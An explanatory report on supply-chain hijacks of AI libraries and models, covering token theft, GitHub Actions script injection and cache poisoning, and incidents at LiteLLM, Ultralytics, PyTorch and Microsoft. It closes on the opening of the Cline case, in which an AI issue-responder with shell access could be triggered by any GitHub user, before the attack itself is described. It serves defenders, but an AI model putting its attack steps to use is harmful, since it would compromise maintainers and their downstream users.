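# Hijacked publisher accounts and release pipelines for AI libraries and models

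## Who can publish an AI library or model, and what do users trust when they download it?

A hijacked release is a malicious version of a software library or AI model that an intruder publishes under the real project's name after taking over the permission to publish it. People who download it have requested the right project from the usual place, but they receive a version that its developers didn't make.

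Most AI software written in Python, the field's main programming language, comes from PyPI, the Python Package Index. A package index is a public service from which users install libraries, which are bundles of ready-made code for use in other programs. Trained models come from model hubs, public services that host model files in versioned repositories. The best-known hub is Hugging Face. Users download a model from a hub as a checkpoint, which contains the model's saved weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the configuration files needed to load it. On either service, a new version goes out when a publisher uploads it. A publisher is a person, an organisation account or an automated system with permission to release new versions under a project's name.

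According to PyPI's *Incident Report* on two hijacked libraries, most malware on PyPI arrives in newly created projects, many with names that imitate a famous project's. A careful user can spot these by their spelling, but a hijacked release appears under the correct name on the project's real page.

### From source code to an installed library

Some maintainers still build a release on a laptop and upload it by hand. Larger projects commonly use an automated process with six stages, and someone could substitute something else at each stage.

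1. The developers keep their code in a source repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. Git identifies each saved state, or commit, by a commit hash, a long string computed from the contents. To mark a release, a maintainer attaches a tag, a readable label such as `v2.1.0`, to one commit. Anyone with write access can slip in a change at this stage, or move the tag to another commit.

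2. The new tag sets off a workflow, a file that tells a service such as GitHub Actions which commands to run and when. Whoever can edit the file controls what comes out at the other end. Workflows also borrow ready-made steps from other projects. The sample in PyPI's *Introducing trusted publishers* (2023) fetches its upload step under the label `release/v1`, and the owners of that step can put new code behind the label whenever they like.

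3. GitHub starts a temporary build machine, which copies the source, installs build tools and runs the commands. Each tool that it downloads runs on the same machine as the code about to ship, and so do any files that it reuses from earlier builds. A malicious tool could alter the result or read the machine's secrets.

4. Out comes the package, often as several files: an archive of the source code and one or more wheels, which are archives ready to install. A library with compiled parts needs separate wheels for different operating systems and Python versions. Nothing forces a wheel to match the public source, so a person who reads only the repository could miss a change that exists only in the wheel.

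5. The workflow uploads the files to PyPI. In the older arrangement it presents a write token, a secret string that lets whoever holds it upload files without logging in. GitHub stores the token as a secret, a value that the workflow calls up by name (`secrets.PYPI_TOKEN` in PyPI's sample) and that never appears in the public file. A thief who copies the token can skip the first four stages and upload a file built anywhere. A newer method, trusted publishing, replaces the stored token with short-lived credentials for one named workflow, and it can add an attestation, a signed record of which workflow and repository produced the file.

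6. A user types `pip install` and the library's name. The installer, pip, picks the newest suitable version, downloads it along with every other library it depends on, and puts the code in place. The code then runs with the user's own permissions. Since the command contained only a name, whatever the earlier stages delivered under that name goes in.

Many users never type a library's name, because they install it as a dependency of another library. They rely on publishers they have not heard of.

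According to *Common questions*, PyPI's help page, a project's owner can upload releases, delete them and add collaborators, while a maintainer can only upload. A hijacker therefore needs only a maintainer's access to publish a malicious release. PyPI requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, when a person logs in through the website, but not when someone uploads with a token. A token's creator can limit it to one project or let it cover every project on the account. If a token that covers every project leaks from a minor one, whoever obtains it can also upload releases to the account's most popular project.

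### From a training run to a loaded model

A model checkpoint reaches users by a shorter route than a library does. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains the term using BERT, an older language model. BERT is an architecture, meaning the model's layers and operations, while `google-bert/bert-base-uncased` is a checkpoint, meaning one set of weights for that architecture. The part of the name before the slash, `google-bert`, is the account that owns the repository.

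After training a model, a developer has a folder of weights and configuration files. A single command, `push_to_hub`, uploads the model to a repository under the developer's own name or an organisation's. According to Hugging Face's reference page *Models*, the command by default uses the write token that an earlier login saved on the developer's computer, and it commits the files directly. This default doesn't require anyone else to review the upload. A developer can instead set `create_pr` to true to open a pull request, which is a proposed change that a colleague can review before accepting it.

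A model's release gives an intruder fewer places to attack than a library's release pipeline (the automated steps from source code to published version), but each is more direct. An intruder with access to the training machine could replace the files before the upload, and one with the token, or with the account of any organisation member who has write access, could upload different files afterwards. If uploads are automated, an intruder could also target the build machine or its workflow. Since June 2026, automated uploads can run without a stored token, as in trusted publishing, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Users can compare a library's package with its readable source code, but a checkpoint has no equivalent, because its weights are a very long list of numbers and a changed list looks much like the original.

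Loading takes one line of Python:

```
AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("google/gemma-7b")
```

The function fetches the configuration, builds an empty model of the right shape, downloads the weights and loads them into the model. Hugging Face's software splits checkpoints larger than 50 gigabytes into several files, called shards, and adds an index that lists which file holds which part of the model. A new commit can therefore replace one shard, or just a configuration file, without changing the rest.

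Some model repositories contain Python code as well as weights, and the loader runs that code if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Opening weights stored in pickle, the older format for PyTorch models, can also execute commands. Hugging Face's loader by default loads a newer format, safetensors, when the repository includes it. An intruder who gained write access to a hub repository could therefore change the model's behaviour or, depending on the format and settings in use, attack the computer that loads it.

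### Fixed names and changeable names

The two channels differ most in what happens to a name after publication. On PyPI, a file's name combines the project, the version number and the type of distribution, and PyPI never lets anyone reuse a file name, even if the owner deletes the whole project and recreates it. *Closing the Delete File + Re-upload File Loophole* (Cordasco, 2015) quotes the January 2015 message in which Donald Stufft, one of PyPI's developers, announced the rule. Because a publisher can delete a file but not replace it, a hijacker of a PyPI project has to release a new version, with a new number that anyone watching the project can see.

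Until July 2026, a publisher could not alter the existing files in a PyPI release but could add new ones, even if the release was years old. Pip chooses the file that best fits the user's system, so a hijacker could have added a wheel for a new version of Python to an old, trusted release, and some users who asked for exactly that release would have received it. PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). It knew of no attack that had used this gap, which its staff attributed to attackers not having noticed it. The change affects few legitimate projects. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, only 56 had published a wheel for Python 3.14 more than two weeks after the release it belonged to. Newer releases still accept additional files, and PyPI advises users not to rely on the restriction yet, because they cannot look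 up whether a given release still accepts new files.

A model repository keeps its files on a branch, a line of commits whose name always points to the newest one. The default branch is `main`. When a user calls `from_pretrained` without specifying a version, the `revision` setting defaults to `"main"`, according to Hugging Face's current reference page. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives the same default for the "Auto" classes, which select the right architecture automatically, and *Download files from the Hub* describes the same behaviour for fetching single files. An intruder who commits to `main` can therefore change what these users download without a new version number, a new model name or any change to the users' code.

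Copies on the user's own disk give only a little protection against a changed model. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, the software keeps a folder for each commit and records which commit `main` last pointed to. An offline machine keeps using the old copy, but an online one checks the hub and, if `main` has moved, downloads any changed files. A server could therefore load different weights after a restart, although nobody on the team had decided to upgrade. The repository's commit history would ordinarily show the change, but someone would have to check it.

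Several other common names can change in the same way. Anyone with write access to a Git repository can point a tag at another commit, even though tags look permanent. The tag on a container image (a bundle of a program with everything it needs to run) can usually be moved too, and the common tag `latest` is meant to move. Files attached to a GitHub release can be replaced unless the project has turned on release immutability.

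On 19 October 2026, an intruder used a developer's GitHub account to replace the files on five existing releases of a command-line tool from OVHcloud, a French cloud company, with versions containing a program that steals secrets. Markovic (2026) reported in *Info-stealing malware slipped into OVHcloud CLI releases on GitHub* that OVHcloud had left release immutability off. The intruder did not touch the source code or build pipeline, and the version numbers stayed the same. A customer raised the alarm, and the files were blocked after 94 minutes, by the count in Targett (2026), *OVHCloud repository hacked*.

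### Pinning

Users can guard against changes in the files a name refers to by pinning, which means fixing an installation or download to one exact version, file hash or revision. How much pinning protects them depends on which of these they fix.

A version pin names the release:

```
transformers==5.10.1
```

If a project's list of requirements specifies an exact version of a library, pip ignores any later version, including a hijacked one. Many installations don't specify a version. LiteLLM, a library through which programs call many different AI models, normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week. After attackers published malicious versions of it early in 2026, PyPI compared the downloads of those versions with the usual rate and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of installations had taken the newest release. The figure is rough, and it counts installations rather than people, so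 automated systems that reinstall everything at each run can make up a large share of it.

A lock file goes further. It lists every library a program needs, including the indirect ones, and gives for each the exact version and the hashes of the acceptable files. A file hash is a fingerprint computed from the contents, and any change to the file produces a different one. An entry looks like this, with an invented hash cut short:

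```
transformers==5.10.1 --hash=sha256:9c1e47...
```

If the download does not match the recorded hash, the installer stops. This catches a file that was replaced under the same version number, which a version pin misses. Tools such as `uv lock` and `pip-compile --generate-hashes` write lock files with these hashes. Many people use the output of `pip freeze` as a lock file, but it records only names and versions.

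Someone caught the OVHcloud replacement because they had pinned the file's hash in an automated build, according to *OVHcloud CLI Supply Chain Compromise* (Bisi, 2026). Bisi cautions that an intruder who can replace a download can often also replace the list of checksums that many projects publish next to it. A hash is most useful when the user recorded it earlier and keeps it somewhere else.

For a checkpoint the equivalent is a revision pin. A revision is one exact state of a model repository, identified by its commit hash, and Hugging Face gives this example:

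```
AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d", trust_remote_code=True,
    revision="ed94a7c6247d8aedce4647f00f20de6875b5b292")
```

The `revision` setting also accepts a branch or a tag. Tags can move, so `revision="v1.0"` does not pin a model to a fixed version, even though it appears to. Hugging Face recommends using the commit hash as an extra precaution for models that include their own code. The standard examples on the same page load well-known models by name alone, so a newcomer who copies them will get whatever version is on `main`.

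None of these pins ensures that the pinned version was safe to begin with. If someone creates a lock file while a malicious version is on the index, the file will record the malicious version's hash, and the installer will then enforce that hash. Users also have to update their pins eventually, if only to get security fixes, and each time they have to trust whoever can publish at that moment. Some users add a dependency cooldown, an installer setting that refuses versions published less than a chosen time ago, hoping that somebody else will find any problem first.

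## How do attackers steal the credentials that allow publishing?

PyPI and Hugging Face accept an upload if it comes with a valid credential, which is a password, a token or some other proof of permission. They cannot verify who is sending the file, so an attacker who has a copy of the credential can publish just as the real publisher would. Attackers hijacked several AI libraries this way in 2026, and where the cause is known, they had usually copied a token.

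### Five ways to lose a credential

Some credentials leak by accident. A developer pastes a token into a script for a quick test and later uploads the script to a public repository, or a build prints all its settings to a public log. Deleting the file doesn't undo the leak, because Git keeps the earlier commit and a stranger may already have a copy. The owner has to revoke the token so that the service stops accepting it. In May 2026 LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a configuration file containing a master key. When they noticed, they removed the file but didn't revoke the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reported that an attacker used the key in October to obtain a token for all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories, and then hijacked a release.

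Build machines often hold several valuable credentials because a release pipeline needs them to publish. Many pipelines pass these credentials as environment variables, which are named values that any program in the same job can read. An altered test tool or scanner can therefore send an attacker the publishing token, even though only the last step needs it, and the build still finishes as usual.

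Phishing means tricking a person into handing over a password. In July 2025, attackers emailed PyPI users from a domain spelled "pypj" instead of "pypi" and asked them to verify their email address. The email linked to a copy of PyPI's login page. The copy forwarded what users typed to the real PyPI, so the login seemed to work, and the attackers kept the password. They used one maintainer's account to upload malicious versions of num2words, a library that writes numbers out as words.

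An infostealer is malware that steals passwords without needing a fake login page. Once it runs on a maintainer's computer, it copies the passwords saved in the browser and opens the files where programming tools keep their tokens. Those files are usually in the same place on every machine, including the one where Hugging Face's login command saves a write token. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) analyses an infostealer that attackers put into a Microsoft library. Its targets included Hugging Face tokens, saved Git passwords and the settings files of pip and npm, the package installer for JavaScript.

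Attackers can also steal a session cookie, a string that a website gives the browser after the user logs in. The browser sends it with every later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again for each page. Malware can copy the cookie from the disk, and a fake login page that relays the user's details to the real site can intercept the cookie that the site sends back. The thief then loads the cookie into another browser and is logged in as the maintainer. Some sites ask for the password again before a sensitive step such as creating a token, which stops a thief who has only the cookie, but infostealer malware often takes the password too.

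### What two-factor login can and cannot stop

Since the beginning of 2024, PyPI has required two-factor login from everyone who publishes, so a stolen password is no longer enough to log in. The requirement does little against the theft of credentials that PyPI issues after login.

A second factor protects a maintainer's login, but not the tokens and session cookies issued after it. Suppose a maintainer logs in to PyPI with her password and a code from her phone, then creates a token for her project's build machine. PyPI can't require a phone code when the machine uploads a release, because nobody is there to type one. A thief with a copy of the token can therefore upload a release without a code too. A copied session cookie also lets a thief skip the second factor, because the site issued it to someone who had already passed both checks.

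A fake login page can ask for the code from a maintainer's phone along with her password, then send both to the real site before the code expires. A hardware key prevents this. It is a small device that signs a challenge from the website, and the signature covers the site's domain name as the browser reports it. If a maintainer uses her key on a page at a misspelled domain, the real PyPI won't accept the result, even if she doesn't notice the misspelling. PyPI recommends hardware keys for this reason. It also advises maintainers to protect their email and GitHub accounts with a second factor, since an intruder may be able to reach a project through either. But uploading with a token doesn't require the hardware key, so the key cannot stop a thief who has a token.

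Narrowing a token's scope limits the damage if the token is stolen. For example, restricting a PyPI token to a single project protects the account's other projects, but an attacker who steals the token can still publish to that project.

An expiry date limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. PyPI describes its API tokens as long-lived, so a thief can keep one for months and use it after people have forgotten the theft, if they noticed it at all. LiteLLM's master key still worked five months after the developers exposed it. A 90-day expiry date would have made it useless by October, but would not have stopped a thief who used it within a week.

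Trusted publishing uses short-lived credentials, which leave a thief far less time still. They offer less protection while malicious code is running on the build machine, since the code can request a new credential whenever it needs one. Read found code for a similar request in the second of the two malicious Microsoft releases. In workflows with the necessary permission, the code requested short-lived identity tokens from GitHub that an attacker could exchange for access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, without any stored secret.

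### LiteLLM and telnyx, March 2026

The best-documented theft of a publishing token from an AI library began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security. Developers add Trivy to their release pipelines to check each build for known flaws, so it runs on many machines that hold publishing credentials.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions environment in late February 2026 and extracted a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. According to the advisory text in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), the team did not revoke all the credentials at once, and during the few days the replacement took, an intruder with one valid token could have copied the new secrets as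 the team created them.

On 19 March, at about 17:43 UTC, the attackers used the access they had kept to trigger Trivy's own release process through `aqua-bot`, an automated account belonging to the project. This published a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also attacked `trivy-action` and `setup-trivy`, the ready-made steps that many GitHub workflows use to run the scanner. They moved 76 of the 77 existing tags on `trivy-action` (75, according to a passage Aqua later added to its account) and all seven on `setup-trivy` to malicious commits. Workflows that already used one of those tags now fetched the attackers' code.

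The attackers disguised the change. For each tag, they started from the current source code, replaced a single file, and copied the author's name, dates and message from the commit the tag had originally pointed to. The new file ran the code that stole credentials and then the real scanner, so users saw an ordinary scan report. On GitHub's own build machines, the malicious code searched the memory of the program that runs the job, where GitHub holds the workflow's secrets.

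A close look would have exposed the forged commits. GitHub had signed the original commits, but the forged ones had no signature. Some were also dated 2021 or 2022, even though the commit before them was from March 2026. Pipelines don't ordinarily check signatures or commit dates before they run a tool.

The attackers labelled part of their code "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", after a criminal group that security companies already knew. Aqua Security says someone else could have planted the label, but considers the attribution to TeamPCP plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

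LiteLLM's pipeline ran on CircleCI, a service that does the same job as GitHub Actions. The company's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in how they had set it up:

- The pipeline fetched Trivy without pinning a version, so it could receive a malicious one.
- All the steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read what the publishing step needed.
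- The credentials for publishing to PyPI, and for publishing container images, sat in that environment as fixed values that stayed valid from one build to the next.

Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers obtained the credentials through a compromised Trivy package that ran during a security scan and had access to the environment variables. They don't specify which Trivy component it was, but the malicious program itself, version 0.69.4, seems more likely than the altered `trivy-action`, which developers use in GitHub workflows. Aqua Security found that the program collected environment variables, which is consistent with their account.

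The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 soon afterwards. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports initial evidence that they bypassed the official workflows and uploaded the files directly to PyPI. Nobody had added malicious code to the main branch of the source repository.

In the same notice, LiteLLM's developers wrote that the attackers might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. This could have been worse than a stolen token, since an owner's account can do more than upload. The later explanation from Dholakia and Jaff refers to credentials from the pipeline, and PyPI, which worked with the maintainers on the response, attributes the uploads to an exposed API token. The evidence therefore favours a token, although the company also replaced its maintainers' accounts as a precaution. Outside researchers also traced the attack to the Trivy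 scanner, and BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) credits Rami McCarthy with connecting LiteLLM's CircleCI pipeline to the earlier attack on Trivy.

The exact time of the theft is not public, but the dates of the malicious Trivy releases narrow it down. Version 0.69.4 was available for a little over three hours on the evening of 19 March, and the attackers published two more malicious versions as container images on 22 March. They therefore had the token for less than five days before they used it. Aqua Security published guidance for Trivy's users on 20 March. If the theft happened on the 19th, LiteLLM's developers could have prevented the hijack by revoking their PyPI token during the next four days.

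Pinning the Trivy scanner to an exact earlier version would have kept the malicious one out. Keeping the publishing token away from the scanner would have stopped the attackers from getting it even if the malicious version had run. The other precautions would have made little difference. Hardware keys would not have helped because nobody had to log in. A token restricted to LiteLLM would still have let the attackers hijack that project. An expiry date would have helped only if it had fallen within those few days.

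LiteLLM's developers chose similar remedies. They planned separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing, and began to pin the tools that the pipeline downloads. On 30 March they announced a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt pipeline with isolated environments. According to PyPI, LiteLLM has also adopted trusted publishing.

On 27 March, three days after the LiteLLM uploads, attackers published malicious versions of telnyx, the Python library for Telnyx's phone and messaging services. PyPI attributes both hijacks directly to API tokens exposed through Trivy, although the three-day gap would also have allowed attackers to steal the telnyx token from a Telnyx developer who had installed the malicious LiteLLM. PyPI's report does not trace the telnyx token step by step, as Dholakia and Jaff do for LiteLLM's. Telnyx has adopted trusted publishing too.

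### Two hijacks without a confirmed cause

On 30 April 2026 an intruder published versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles much of the routine code for training a model. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes the uploads to a compromised publisher account. The project's developers have not confirmed this. They wrote in their advisory that the root cause was still under investigation, and that sentence appears in both OSV's copy, *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), as of 12 May, and GitLab's, *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), updated on 8 June.

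It is therefore unknown whether the intruder took an account, a token or control of the pipeline. Outsiders have trouble telling these apart. A token acts on behalf of the account that created it, so an upload with a stolen token can look the same as one made after logging in with a stolen password. "Account compromise" in a security company's first report may mean only that an unauthorized person published the release through the legitimate account.

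The cause of the hijack at Microsoft is unknown too. On 17 November 2026, an intruder published two malicious versions of `agent-framework`, 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, within 33 minutes. The package is part of Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by using other software. Microsoft (2026) confirmed on 25 November that someone had uploaded both versions to PyPI without authorization, but gave no cause in that announcement.

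Read found no tag or release for version 1.26.1 in Microsoft's repository and no malicious code on the main branch. Microsoft normally publishes a wheel, a source archive and a matching version of a second package, `agent-framework-core`. The intruder uploaded only a wheel, which still depended on version 1.26.0 of `agent-framework-core`. Read concluded that someone may have built the file outside the normal process and uploaded it directly. That would make a stolen token or login more likely than a hijacked pipeline, but we can't tell from this evidence which of those credentials the intruder had or where it was stolen.

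Microsoft also closed the project's GitHub repository and said it would stay closed until the company was confident that reopening it was safe. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on 1 December that there was still no date for reopening it. According to Microsoft, the intruder altered only the `agent-framework` package, which mainly installs the toolkit's other parts. This is equally consistent with a token limited to a single project and with an intruder who had wider access but picked the package that most users install by name.

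Attackers had already used direct uploads against Microsoft in May 2026, when they published three malicious versions of durabletask, a library for one of its cloud services. StepSecurity found no tag, release or pipeline run for any of them in the company's repository. The cause is known in that case. The attackers had stolen the package's PyPI token, according to Read. The two incidents are similar, but Read had not linked them as of 17 November.

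A smaller AI project, pantheon-agents, suffered the same kind of attack in June. Averlon's *GHSA-93qj-5q5v-3c2h* (2026) states that an attacker used a stolen, long-lived PyPI token to upload versions 0.6.1 and 0.6.2, while the project's source repository and tags were unaffected.

### How one theft leads to the next

Some people who install a hijacked library also publish software. If the malicious release steals their publishing tokens, the attackers can use them to hijack other projects, whose users include still more publishers. PyPI expects attackers to repeat this cycle for as long as it yields new credentials. The hijacks of Trivy and LiteLLM were consecutive rounds of this cycle, and LiteLLM's users were the next victims. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) cites an analysis by the security firm CloudSEK, which found that the attackers had stolen cloud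 keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations through LiteLLM.

The cycle also includes tools that few people would consider part of a release. In May 2026, a GitHub developer installed a malicious build of Nx Console, an extension for a widely used code editor. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the build was available for about 18 minutes, and the intruders then stole about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. OpenAI, Grafana Labs and Mistral AI were also victims.

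Attackers have automated parts of this process. Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself, and it adds malicious code to open-source packages whose developers' credentials have been stolen. Sonatype reports that the malicious Lightning releases gathered credentials and also contained code to publish infected versions of other packages. With such programs, attackers don't have to sort through stolen tokens by hand to find the next project to infect.

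Krebs attributes much of this to TeamPCP, which appeared in late 2025, planted malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools and extorted money from victims. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told him that the group was a community of skilled individuals with no single operator. In May someone published the source code of the worm's third version, and TeamPCP soon used it to recruit others, offering $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever carried out the largest attack with it. The rules scored participants by how many downloads their hijacked packages had, which gave them a reason to target the most popular libraries. TeamPCP also said it would buy any useful access that participants obtained.

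The contest makes later attacks harder to attribute. Until May, finding the worm's code in a malicious release was fair evidence that TeamPCP was involved. Since then anyone has been able to use it, so the similar code in pantheon-agents, for example, doesn't establish who stole that project's token.

On 26 August 2026, police in Western Australia charged two men, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were "principal participants" in the hacking group TeamPCP and received cryptocurrency for their roles (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*). The charges against the 21-year-old include unauthorised modification of data and dealing with the proceeds of crime. Some of the businesses the group broke into later faced extortion, according to an FBI advisory cited in *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread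 open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026).

Police estimate that the campaign enabled the theft of more than 500,000 credentials and potentially compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. CloudSEK's figure for LiteLLM alone is more than twice as many organisations, so the two figures must measure different things, and neither gives a reliable total.

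The hijacks continued after the arrests. An attacker whom nobody has publicly identified hijacked LiteLLM again in October, and the malicious Agent Framework releases followed in November. Neither incident has a confirmed link to TeamPCP. Credentials stolen earlier in the year also remain a risk, because anyone who has bought or copied one can use it until it expires or its owner revokes it.

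## How can an outsider make a project's own build system publish malicious code?

Open-source projects let strangers propose changes, and many test each proposal automatically before a maintainer looks at it. Testing code means running it, so a stranger who opens a pull request can often make the project's build machines run commands of their choice. If those machines have any connection to the release pipeline, the stranger may be able to change what the project publishes without first stealing a password or token.

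### How a stranger's text becomes a command

GitHub Actions offers two main triggers for running a workflow when someone opens a pull request. Under `pull_request`, if the request comes from a stranger's copy of the repository, GitHub treats the run as untrusted, withholds the project's secrets and issues a read-only token. Under `pull_request_target`, the run receives the project's secrets and can receive a token that writes to the repository. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, this is safe by default because the workflow runs only the project's own code. This trigger suits jobs such as labeling pull requests.

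The danger comes when a maintainer adds a line to the same workflow to fetch the stranger's code for testing. Fetching the code does no harm, but the next step might be `make test`, which runs whatever commands the stranger has put in a file called Makefile. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) traces the break-in at Trivy, which led to the theft of LiteLLM's token, to a workflow of this kind.

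A workflow can also be vulnerable without fetching any outside code. In script injection, an outsider supplies a piece of text that the workflow pastes into a command. StepSecurity found this line in a ready-made step that Ultralytics, a computer-vision company, had written for its own workflows:

```
git pull origin ${{ github.head_ref || github.ref }}
```

GitHub replaces the part in braces with the name of the pull request's branch, and only then passes the line to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. A branch called `fix-typo` causes no trouble. But the stranger chooses the name, and a shell treats text inside `$( )` as a command to run first. GitGuardian, a company that searches GitHub for leaked secrets, gives the harmless example `$(id)`, which makes the machine print the current user's identity. Issue titles and comments can carry commands in the same way. To prevent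 this, the workflow can store the name in an environment variable, which the shell handles as plain text:

```
env:
  BRANCH: ${{ github.head_ref }}
run: git pull origin "$BRANCH"
```

Either weakness gives the outsider one run on one temporary machine, which GitHub deletes afterwards. If that run has a publishing token, he can steal it. If it doesn't, he may be able to use the build cache to reach a later run that does. Workflows save downloaded libraries and tools in the cache so that later builds don't have to download them again. A later build looks them up by a key, often computed from the list of dependencies, and GitHub returns whatever somebody saved under that key.

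All workflows on a repository's default branch share one cache. `pull_request_target` runs count as part of that branch (Nesbitt, 2026, *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*), and until June 2026 they could also write to the cache. This allowed cache poisoning, in which an outsider places altered files in the cache for a later, trusted build to reuse. Besides replacing a library, a poisoned cache entry can overwrite other files on the build machine when it is unpacked, including the scripts of steps that are about to run (Khan, *Cacheract*).

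### Ultralytics, December 2024

Ultralytics develops YOLO, a family of models that find and label objects in images, and publishes a Python library for using them. The library had 61 million downloads by the time of the attack (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*). The library's repository had a risky workflow trigger, a script injection flaw and a cache that the release workflow also used.

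All of this was known beforehand. Security researchers had documented the trigger and the injection technique since at least 2021, and Adnan Khan had published a demonstration of cache poisoning in May 2024. A public advisory of 14 August 2024, reproduced in Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-7x29-qqmq-v6qc* (2024), warned that any workflow combining Ultralytics' own ready-made step with `pull_request_target` would let an attacker run commands and steal secrets. It recommended environment variables as the fix. Ultralytics repaired the step, but Nesbitt found that another change brought the flaw back ten days after the advisory.

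On 4 December 2024, a GitHub account named `openimbot` opened draft pull requests 18018 and 18020. Each came from a branch whose name contained a command to download and run a script. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI pwn request supply chain attack* identifies `format.yml` as the workflow that inserted the branch name into a shell command.

The attacker soon deleted the script for the first pull request, but GitGuardian had kept a copy. The script searched the build machine's memory for the cache server's address and access token, then sent both to a temporary web address. Its method came from Khan's published demonstration. GitGuardian dates the activity on this pull request to between 19:57 and 20:32. It suspects that the attacker never used the second pull request, because the script that request pointed to seems never to have reached GitHub.

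The attacker used access to the cache to replace files that the release workflow would reuse. The workflow then restored the poisoned cache, ran the attacker's code while building the package, and uploaded the result through trusted publishing with the project's legitimate short-lived credentials. It published version 8.3.41 at 20:51 UTC, according to the PyPI log quoted in *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024).

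Reviewing the source code would not have revealed the malicious code, because it entered two of the library's files, `model.py` and `downloads.py`, on the build machine and never appeared in the public repository. To find it, a reviewer would have had to unpack the published library and compare it with the repository. Reading the workflow files could have exposed the risky trigger, but not the poisoned files in the build cache, which outsiders can't inspect.

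According to the log, 8.3.41 was removed at 09:15 the next morning, after about 12 hours. At 12:47 the project released 8.3.42 as a fix, but it also contained the malicious code. Although the source was clean, the workflow had restored the poisoned cache again. This version stayed up for an hour. Glenn Jocher, the company's founder, then traced the fault to the release workflow and stopped automatic releases, as reported in TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*. Versions 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 were clean.

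On 7 December users received malicious code again, in versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, which the attacker had uploaded directly to PyPI with an API token. According to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis*, the token was still valid and still available to the project's GitHub workflow, possibly left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing. PyPI could tell the two waves apart because the first had signed attestations from the genuine workflow and the second had none. Schulz and colleagues mention a suspicion that the attacker had taken over Jocher's PyPI account, but the API token is enough to explain the uploads.

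Revoking that token after the first wave would have prevented the second. Khan wrote in the project's discussion of the incident that Ultralytics should treat every secret as stolen, because the attacker had also acted through `UltralyticsAssistant`, the project's automated account. Jocher called the attack sophisticated, but William Woodruff, a Trail of Bits engineer who reconstructed it, disagreed. He said the attacker had used a ready-made script against a publicly documented weakness, and the August advisory supports his view.

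### PyTorch's permanent build machines

The attacker at Ultralytics needed the cache because GitHub discards its machines after each job. Some projects attach their own machines, known as self-hosted runners, which by default keep running between jobs. A stranger's job can therefore leave behind a program that monitors later jobs with more permissions. GitHub advises against using self-hosted runners for public repositories.

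In the summer of 2023, Khan and another security researcher, John Stawinski, showed how this could affect PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for building AI models. They reported their findings to Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security flaws, and published their account in January 2024.

PyTorch used GitHub's default setting, which requires a maintainer to approve automatic tests only for people who have never contributed. The researchers corrected a typo in a documentation file. This made them contributors, so the tests on their next pull requests ran without approval (Willison, 2024). They then opened a draft pull request that installed a remote-control program on three of PyTorch's own machines.

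The researchers had full control of at least one machine, so they could wait for a more trusted workflow to run on it and copy the temporary token that GitHub had issued for that job. The token gave them write access to the PyTorch repository. To prove it, they added Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release. They could have attached a malicious file in the same way.

The researchers also used a temporary token to start another workflow containing their own code, which let them take two longer-lived tokens belonging to PyTorch's automated accounts. These tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories, some of them private. In a similar step, they obtained keys for uploading PyTorch releases to Amazon's cloud storage. They believed they could also have changed PyTorch's main branch by having one automated account propose a change, a second approve it and a third merge it,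 but they didn't try. They didn't find out who downloads PyTorch from the Amazon storage, so the number of users a malicious file there would have reached is unknown.

Stawinski and Khan reported the problem on 9 August 2023. In October Meta told them it considered the problem mitigated. They replied that it wasn't fully fixed. Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10 per cent for the delay. Stawinski and Khan recommended requiring approval for every outside collaborator. PyTorch instead added several other controls against abuse, which they had not examined closely enough to judge.

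### Cline, February 2026

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant with more than five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read and responded to each new issue (a bug report or request). Khan found in *Clinejection* that the workflow's settings let anyone with a GitHub account start it by posting an issue, and let the model run shell commands.

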